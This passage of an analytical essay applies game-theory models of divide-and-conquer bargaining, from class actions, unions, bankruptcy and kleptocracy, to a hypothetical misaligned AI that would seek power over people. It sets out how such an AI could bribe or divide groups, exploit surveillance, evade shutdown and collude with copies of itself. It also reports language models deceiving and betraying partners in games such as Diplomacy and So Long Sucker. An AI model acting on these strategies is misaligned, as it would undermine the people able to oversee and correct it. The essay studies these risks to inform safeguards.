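| Each plaintiff decides separately | $1 | $0 |
| Separate decisions, unequal offers banned | $2 | $0 |
| One joint decision | $2 | $2 |

When the defendant makes both offers at the same time, it gives one plaintiff slightly more than $1 and the other nothing. When it makes them in turn, it starts by offering the first plaintiff nothing. The first accepts because, after a refusal, the defendant can pay the second $1 and leave the first alone with a worthless claim. Once the first has accepted, the second is alone with a worthless claim too. A rule that later plaintiffs must receive what earlier ones accepted makes no difference. If the first accepts nothing, the second must also get nothing, and if the first refuses, there is no settlement to match.

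Joint decisions work in both cases. If the plaintiffs commit to accept only unanimously, whoever has the worst offer can take both to trial. Payments between the plaintiffs would also work, because the one offered nothing would gain $1 from a joint trial and could give some of it to the other for refusing to settle. Letting the plaintiffs name their own prices doesn't help, because the defendant needs to settle with only one of them, and they undercut each other until they ask for nothing.

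Joint bargaining matters more in large groups. Suppose the plaintiffs could win $100 in total at trial at a shared cost of $20, for a net gain of $80. If they decide separately, two plaintiffs would settle for a total of $70, and ten would settle for a total of about $51. Che and Spier point out that low settlements also give companies less reason to prevent accidents. They see this as an argument for class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people, and for courts that check whether a settlement treats all class members fairly.

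Joint bargaining may, however, send more cases to trial. Suppose each side's trial costs are 4, and each plaintiff's claim is worth 3.5 with a probability of 5 per cent and 2.5 otherwise. The defendant doesn't know which. By Che and Spier's formulas, nearly 10 per cent of cases go to trial if the plaintiffs bargain jointly, compared with 0.25 per cent if they bargain separately.

A class of plaintiffs can also break up. Che argued in 1996 that people with weak claims are more likely to join a class, because they want the average award, while those with strong claims prefer to sue alone. *Allocation Rules and the Stability of Mass Tort Class Actions* (Teitelbaum 2018) examines how the way the money is divided affects whether plaintiffs stay.

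Posner and colleagues also apply the idea of divide and conquer to labour law and bankruptcy. In the United States, once most workers in a bargaining unit have chosen a union, the employer must negotiate with it about everyone's pay. In *Medo Photo Supply Corp. v. Labor Board* (1944), a company had recognised a union after 18 of its 26 shipping workers chose it. Some of the workers then offered to drop the union in return for a raise, and the company agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the company should have dealt with the union. Without this rule, an employer could dissolve a union by offering raises to just enough of its members.

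The rule would be dangerous if employers could choose the union. In a case summarised by Justia, the National Labor Relations Board found that an employer had broken the law by recognising a union that only a minority of the workers had authorised. Secrecy also helps protect the workers' choice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The NLRA* (2013), the Board holds a secret ballot when a union or workers request one with the signatures of at least 30 per cent of the workforce. The signatures are less anonymous than the ballot, since somebody has to collect them. This protection also limits workers' freedom, because one who could have negotiated a higher wage alone is bound by the union's agreement.

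Creditors of a failing company face a similar problem. Each wants to seize what it can before the others do, even if the company would be worth more intact, and the company can placate its most dangerous creditors by paying them first. American bankruptcy law stops creditors from collecting separately and can reverse some recent payments. Creditors with similar claims then vote on a plan that must treat them alike. The plan needs support from more than half of the creditors who vote, and those supporters must hold at least two thirds of the debt owed to voters, so a single small creditor cannot block the plan to demand more.

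In *Settlement with Multiple Plaintiffs*, Spier (2002) reaches a related result for two people suing a defendant who may not be able to pay both. If the plaintiffs are likely to win or lose together, separate negotiations fail, and bargaining jointly makes the parties and society better off.

### A constitution as a signal to resist

Groups can also fail to act together because they disagree about what to resist. One group may see a new tax as robbery while another sees it as ordinary politics. Weingast treats defending citizens' rights as a coordination problem that people in different positions find hard to solve without a common standard. A constitution can provide that standard by publicly stating which acts all groups should resist, including acts that hurt only one of them.

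The payoffs that Cason and Mui used in the laboratory show why a clear line matters. Suppose the leader robs A, and B thinks that A will treat this as the signal for joint resistance with probability *p*. Joint resistance costs B 2 now but brings it 6 more in every later round than doing nothing would. Resisting alone costs it 1 and brings no later gain. With a discount factor of δ, B resists if

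*p* ≥ (1 − δ)/(7δ − 1)

If δ is 0.3, B has to be at least 64 per cent sure of A's support. A ban on "excessive" taxes may not make B that sure, but a ban on any tax without a vote in parliament might. If δ is 0.5, 20 per cent is enough, so a clear rule matters most when people are impatient.

Weingast's historical example is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s, the Crown attacked the Whigs with Tory support. James II then turned on the Tories, and in 1688 the two parties joined to replace him. The settlement of 1689 listed acts that no monarch could commit, such as raising taxes or keeping an army in peacetime without parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories still disagreed about a great deal, but they now agreed on which acts neither would accept.

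The political scientist Peter Ordeshook likewise describes constitutions as devices for selecting an equilibrium. They resemble the rule to drive on the right, which people obey mainly because they expect others to. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the idea to law in general, which they think depends on ordinary people being ready to punish violations.

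A fixed line can forbid something useful, such as an emergency tax during an invasion, and the ruler can see from it how far he can go without provoking anyone. Most lines also do not last. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, cite research by Elkins and colleagues finding that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy survives for only sixteen years. A written constitution is evidently not enough to make a democracy last, although the figure doesn't show how long these democracies would have lasted without one.

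### Less outside money

In the kleptocracy model of Acemoglu and colleagues, foreign aid helps pay for the bribe that deters a challenge, so cutting aid limits what the ruler can take. With a discount factor of 0.6, cutting aid from 0.3125 to 0.1 per period lowers the highest possible tax from 50 to 27 per cent.

Donors could do better by promising to continue the aid under a new government. Aid would then work like mineral income, which restrains the ruler only if the groups are patient.

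The equivalent remedy for mineral income is to pay it directly to the population. If the minerals yield 0.5 per period and the ruler controls the money, each group ends up with about 0.42 at the same discount factor. If each group received half of the money regardless of who was in power, each would end up with about 0.58, even though the ruler could raise the tax from about 9 to 18 per cent.

Cutting aid also hurts people who depend on the schools or clinics it pays for. And it can't stop open favouritism, which needs no outside money.

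### If the ruler controls the courts

The main objection to all these rules is that somebody has to enforce them. A ruler who controls the judges can have them approve unequal offers, and one who controls the election office can find out how people voted. In *Inside or Outside the System?*, Posner and Vermeule criticise a common argument in public law, in which a scholar describes officials as selfish and then asks the same officials to adopt a public-spirited reform. A proposal that a kleptocrat put the country's mineral income out of his own reach has this flaw.

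People may want a rule that binds them. Rasmusen and Ramseyer argue that legislators may allow the authorities to enforce a ban on bribery because they would otherwise accept bribes too small to make up for what they lose by passing the laws they were bribed to pass. In their example, five legislators could lose 10 each in return for almost nothing, so an effective ban is worth nearly 50 to them together. Legislators in disciplined factions that can extract large bribes have much less reason to support a ban.

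Weingast argues more generally that a constitution can enforce itself. The ruler obeys it even if he doesn't fear the judges, because breaking it would lead both groups to resist him. A ruler who packs the supreme court or cancels an election may provoke this resistance. Each group takes part because it expects the other to and may need the same help later.

This works only if both groups see the violation and recognise it as one. A cancelled election is obvious to everybody, but a ruler who secretly marks ballot papers breaks the rule without alerting either group. Dal Bó notes that if a briber has a spy who can see the votes, public voting is better than secret voting, because constituents can then see the votes too. A ruler can also move in small steps, replacing one judge this year and changing one electoral boundary the next, so that no single act seems worth a revolt.

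The threat of joint resistance also fails if one group does not expect to need the other's help, as when the leader in Cason and Mui's game always robs A and rewards B. If B also fears what A would do in power, B may welcome a violation that keeps A out. A ruler whose army can defeat both groups together has no reason to care whether they agree.

The rules therefore protect best where breaking them is hard to hide. A secret ballot is safer if rival parties can inspect the booths and watch the count, because they can then all see tampering at once. The observers need a way to tell the public what they saw, but they don't need the power to punish the ruler.

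## Which assumptions a misaligned AI would satisfy

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It would be in the position of the ruler in these models if people could stop it only by acting together. No AI system holds such a position today, so most claims about one are inferences from the models. The only measurements come from partly comparable cases, such as states funded by oil revenue, and from current AI systems playing games.

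Which assumptions a misaligned AI would satisfy depends largely on whether it still needs people. A dependent AI needs them to run power stations, make chips or approve its decisions. An independent AI has machines that do all this, although a united population might still be able to defeat it. If a united population could not defeat it, the AI would have no reason to divide people. The judgements in the last two columns of the table are inferences.

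| Assumption | Where it matters in the models | AI that depends on people | AI that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside resources | The kleptocrat's bribe to patient groups | Limited, since people control most income | Probably ample |
| The last move after a challenge | The kleptocrat's counteroffer | Only if it learns of the challenge in time | Likely |
| Seeing and targeting individuals | The developer's bribes, the tax authority's list | Only as far as people let it | Likely |
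| Power to punish | Threats against challengers | Mostly through people | Likely |
| Promises that people believe | Bribes that the ruler pays later | Possible, if someone can punish a breach | Doubtful |
| No rival buyer | Buying a majority for pennies | Doubtful | Depends on other AIs |
| Losses that payment can make good | Bribes to a pivotal group | Usually | Not if the group is sure it will die |
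| A need for labour or taxes | The kleptocrat's income, and the subjects' hope of a tolerable future | Yes | No |

### Income that does not come from people

A kleptocrat who lives on taxes needs people to keep working. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), states need citizens to pay taxes and staff the police and the army, and they need most people to obey the law without coercion. Even a totalitarian state relies on human agents, who may refuse an order. AI could weaken this dependence by producing the state's income and replacing its human agents.

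Kulveit and colleagues argue, without measurements, that whole economies and states could drift away from human interests even if no ruler intends it. The argument also applies to a single ruler, because a ruler who needs fewer people has fewer to keep content. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while the machines still needed human technicians, an AI ruler would still depend on those technicians.

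Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made a related argument about human rulers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone seizing power normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but could replace them with obedient AI systems. Each soldier the ruler replaces with a machine lets the ruler survive more desertions. In the earlier example with ten beneficiaries, being able to survive more desertions turned likely defeat into near-certain safety.

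*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. A state that lives on oil gains little by educating its people. A state that lived on AI would gain even less, since an oil industry at least needs some workers and will eventually run out of oil. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies). Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would see a similar dependence on AI companies as a sign that governments were losing their reason to invest in people.

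But oil money alone does not determine how a ruler treats people. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that how much rulers with oil money spend on the population depends on the threats they see to their own power. If they are right, people would have more to fear from an AI they could not threaten than from one that was merely rich.

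In the kleptocracy model, it also matters whether the income continues after the ruler falls. AI income works like aid if people can remove the AI only by switching off the machines that produce the income. If they could keep the machines running under their own control, the income works like minerals, and the AI can take much less from patient groups. People who know how to run the factories and the power grid without the AI are therefore better protected from it, even if they never have to do so.

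### A bribed group that expects nothing afterwards

The kleptocrat's bribe also worked partly because the subjects would still get something under the kleptocrat in later periods. In the example, group B goes back to paying 50 per cent after the bribe and has a payoff of 0.125 in every later period. An AI that needs neither labour nor taxes might leave B with nothing. Suppose B expects this, whatever the AI promises, and let the "tax" stand for anything the AI takes, such as land or electricity.

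If the AI has outside resources of *Z* per period and no mineral income, it can give B at most the 0.75 of the earlier example plus *Z* in the current period. Joining A is still worth 0.5 in every period. The bribe therefore works if

0.75 + *Z* ≥ 0.5/(1 − δ)

The table compares the outside resources the ruler needs for the full tax.

| Discount factor | B expects 0.125 in each later period | B expects nothing later |
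|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.6 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.125 | 4.25 |

The columns differ by the present value of the 0.125 per period that B no longer expects. The difference is fairly small because the full tax left B with little to lose. At a discount factor of 0.9, the AI needs more than four times what the two groups together produce under the full tax. A dependent AI is unlikely to have that much, but an independent one might if its machines produced far more than people do.

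More importantly, the ruler can no longer survive by taking less, as the kleptocrat could. If B expects nothing in any case, a promise of lower taxes has no value to it. An AI therefore falls if it has fewer outside resources than the last column requires. This gives an AI that still lacks resources a strong reason to convince people that they will have a place in its future.

### People who expect to die

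This calculation treats losing everything as a loss of income, so it doesn't cover death. If B's members are certain that the AI will kill them before they can spend the bribe, and joining A gives them even a 10 per cent chance of survival, no payment to them will keep them passive. They might accept money for their children, but only if they thought the children would be safe.

Doubt about the AI's aims makes bribery possible again. Suppose joint resistance carries a 30 per cent risk that the AI will wipe B out. If B thinks the risk of being wiped out later is 20 per cent if it stays passive, passivity is safer and the AI need not pay. If B puts that risk at 32 per cent, passivity adds 2 percentage points of risk, which B might accept in return for a payment, as people accept dangerous jobs for higher wages. The doubtful bystander in the model of Che and colleagues is in a similar position.

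An AI cannot easily remove the doubt by treating B well, because both a harmless AI and a dangerous one that needed B to stay passive would do so. B would learn more from how the AI treats people who cannot help or hinder it.

In a large population, people have an incentive to free ride even if they will all die unless a revolt succeeds. Suppose the revolt has a 30 per cent chance of success, and one more participant raises this chance by one in 100,000 but runs a 1 per cent risk of dying in the fighting. Someone who joins then has about a 29.7 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 30 per cent for someone who stays at home. The AI cannot bribe these people, but it doesn't need to, because each is already better off staying at home. The threat of certain death changes the decision only for groups that can act as one and for individuals whose help is decisive.

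### Surveillance, punishment and the last move

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance wider and more accurate, and think states may become able to predict unrest and stop it before it has any effect. If they are right, an AI ruler would face fewer obstacles than the rulers in earlier sections. The kleptocrat needed visible differences between groups to offer them different terms, but an AI could make each person a separate offer. Good surveillance would also remove the anonymity that encouraged resistance in Cason and Mui's experiment.

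Surveillance is less useful for finding the one person whose hesitation would stop a protest. An AI that read private messages might find some hidden opposition, but people who know their messages are being read may write differently, as Cason and Mui's responders did. People may also not know in advance how many others would have to protest before they joined in.

A dependent AI has little power to punish, because it has to act through people such as police officers, who may refuse. It could withhold its own services from challengers and, like the tax authority in Lima, concentrate this threat on a few people at a time. But if people can switch the AI off within minutes, it has very little time to carry out a threat. An independent AI with its own security forces would be much harder to defy.

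An AI could send millions of people an offer within seconds of a challenge, but it would not always have the last move. Its offer would come too late if two groups planned where the AI could not listen and then acted at the same moment, or if B had already made a binding commitment to A.

### Whether people could rely on an AI's promises

An AI's promises might be easier to check than a human ruler's, because people can read a program but not a dictator's mind. Blockchain escrow, for example, already lets the recipient of a bribe verify a simple payment in advance. But the leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers instead of readable instructions, and researchers cannot yet prove from these numbers that a system will keep its promises. Even such a proof would not cover a retrained version or a successor.

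*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) hints at a more modest check. It used simple two-player games to test models, including reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Those steps were significantly longer when a model's move contradicted its message. An inspector might treat unusual length as a warning sign, but a model can also have an honest reason to think for longer.

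Concern for its reputation can keep an AI from betraying partners while it still needs them. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes repeated games between AI models. Google's Gemini models did relatively worse in longer games because their occasional betrayals could make an opponent stop trusting them for good. OpenAI's models often went back to cooperating after a successful betrayal, and they became more forgiving in the final rounds, when forgiving had little left to gain them. These differences suggest that an AI's reliability depends on how its developer trained it.

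Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate, promise each other support and then move simultaneously, so they are free to break their word. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested models by having each play France in 20 games against the same opponents. OpenAI's o3 typically built a large military but stayed on good terms with the other players. It outscored the Chinese model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, a lead that could easily be chance. The paper suggests that o3's agreements held it back, which would be encouraging, but the lead would also have shrunk if negotiation had simply helped Kimi K2.

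In these games, a player can suffer for breaking promises, but an AI that people could no longer remove would not. It would have no equivalent of the captains in Myerson's model, who can make their leader keep his promises. Its good behaviour while people could still switch it off would be weak evidence of how it would behave later, because an AI that still depends on people benefits from keeping its promises whatever its goals are.

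### Contracts between people and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Under current law, a developer may switch off or retrain a misaligned AI at any time, so the AI has little to gain from being peaceful. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a prisoners' dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

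A contract not to attack would not help, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a new vaccine. In the example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. If the two sides value future exchanges as much as present ones, about 1,700 exchanges are worth more than a successful attack. But if either side discounts each exchange by more than 0.06 per cent relative to the one before, even endless trade is worth less to it than attacking a peaceful partner.

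Salib and Goldstein point out that when trade is valuable enough, the result is a stag hunt, so each side also has to expect the other to be peaceful. If lasting peace is worth 10,000 to each, a side should keep the peace when it thinks the other is at least 1/6 likely to do so. If peace is worth only 6,000, that threshold rises to 1/2. The proposed rights could strengthen these expectations by showing the AI that people intend to trade. They would also give the AI property that a court could seize, so a fine could deter it.

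Salib and Goldstein would give AIs only some of the rights that people have. They argue that a right not to be switched off would not be credible, because people could withdraw it later, and that rights to privacy, unlimited copying and self-improvement would make people less safe. *Consider granting AIs freedom* goes further and discusses giving AIs self-ownership as well as the right to make contracts. It presents this as an alternative to keeping misaligned AIs under strict control.

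Trade can continue even if the AI does everything better than people. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. An AI that was short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to work. But an AI that was short of energy would do better to seize the power supply, because people use energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would then fail.

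The proposal also becomes weaker as the AI becomes stronger. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so it prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 2 per cent, the AI could expect about 93 per cent from fighting, so a peaceful settlement would leave people with at most about 7 per cent.

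Enforceable contracts could also help an AI divide people. They would let people trade with an AI they did not trust, but would also let B rely on the AI's bribe. The three neighbours would have less reason to doubt the developer's promises if a court would enforce them. The law could refuse to enforce contracts that pay people to stay out of a joint decision, much as competition law restricts some exclusive contracts. Salib and Goldstein suggest a broader condition, that the law protect an AI's contracts and property only as long as the AI does not use its wealth to become more able to harm people.

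### Rivals and accomplices

Several companies and states are developing advanced AI, so a misaligned system might have competitors. Another AI or a government could offer B more to resist than the misaligned system offers it to stay passive. As with the competing vote buyers, if a rival can respond in time, the system may have to pay many times more for a coalition.

But rivals can collude, and this might be easier for AIs than for people, especially if the AIs are copies of the same system. Salib and Goldstein warn that contract rights might no longer keep the peace if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves. Rivals also compete only for support that is useful to them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, competition pushes states to hand over more of their defence and economic planning to AI. If so, rivalry could eventually make people's support so unimportant that no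 rival would offer anything for it.

The game So Long Sucker provides some evidence on whether AIs combine against people. In the game, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, four players capture each other's chips, and nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. In *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, members of the public each played against three AIs in January and February 2026. They won 88.4 per cent of 605 completed games, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

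The AIs did not join forces. They directed 86 per cent of their captures at each other, whereas choosing at random among their three opponents, two of them AIs, would have given about 67 per cent. The human player could let them weaken each other and then defeat the survivors. Teams of identical models were not consistently better or worse than mixed ones. People won 93 per cent of 207 games against three copies of Kimi K2 and 88 per cent of 226 games against a mixed team, but only 69 per cent of 13 games against three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

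One model, Gemini 3 Flash, did seem to treat its copies differently. In games between AIs, it offered to look after other models' chips in an "alliance bank", which it later declared closed. In 16 games against copies of itself, it never mentioned the bank. It may have been cooperating with its copies, or it may just have used the trick where it worked, since "alliance bank" also appeared only seven times in 607 games against people.

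Conversation seems to have helped Gemini against other AIs. According to *Deception Scales*, it won 70 per cent of long games when the players could not talk and 90 per cent when they could. All the percentages for long games are multiples of ten, so each may be based on as few as ten games. A reader of *So Long Sucker*, the experimenter's account of the games between AIs, noted the lopsided results and suggested rating the players by skill.

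Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7 per cent of its games against people. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* presents this as a collapse, but the three AIs at each table together won only 11.6 per cent of games, an average of just under 4 per cent each. People finished only about a tenth of the games they opened, and although hardly any left because they were losing, those who stayed may have been better players. The AIs were also far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, and they had no money to offer anyone. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of how a more capable AI would do if it could pay one person to abandon another.
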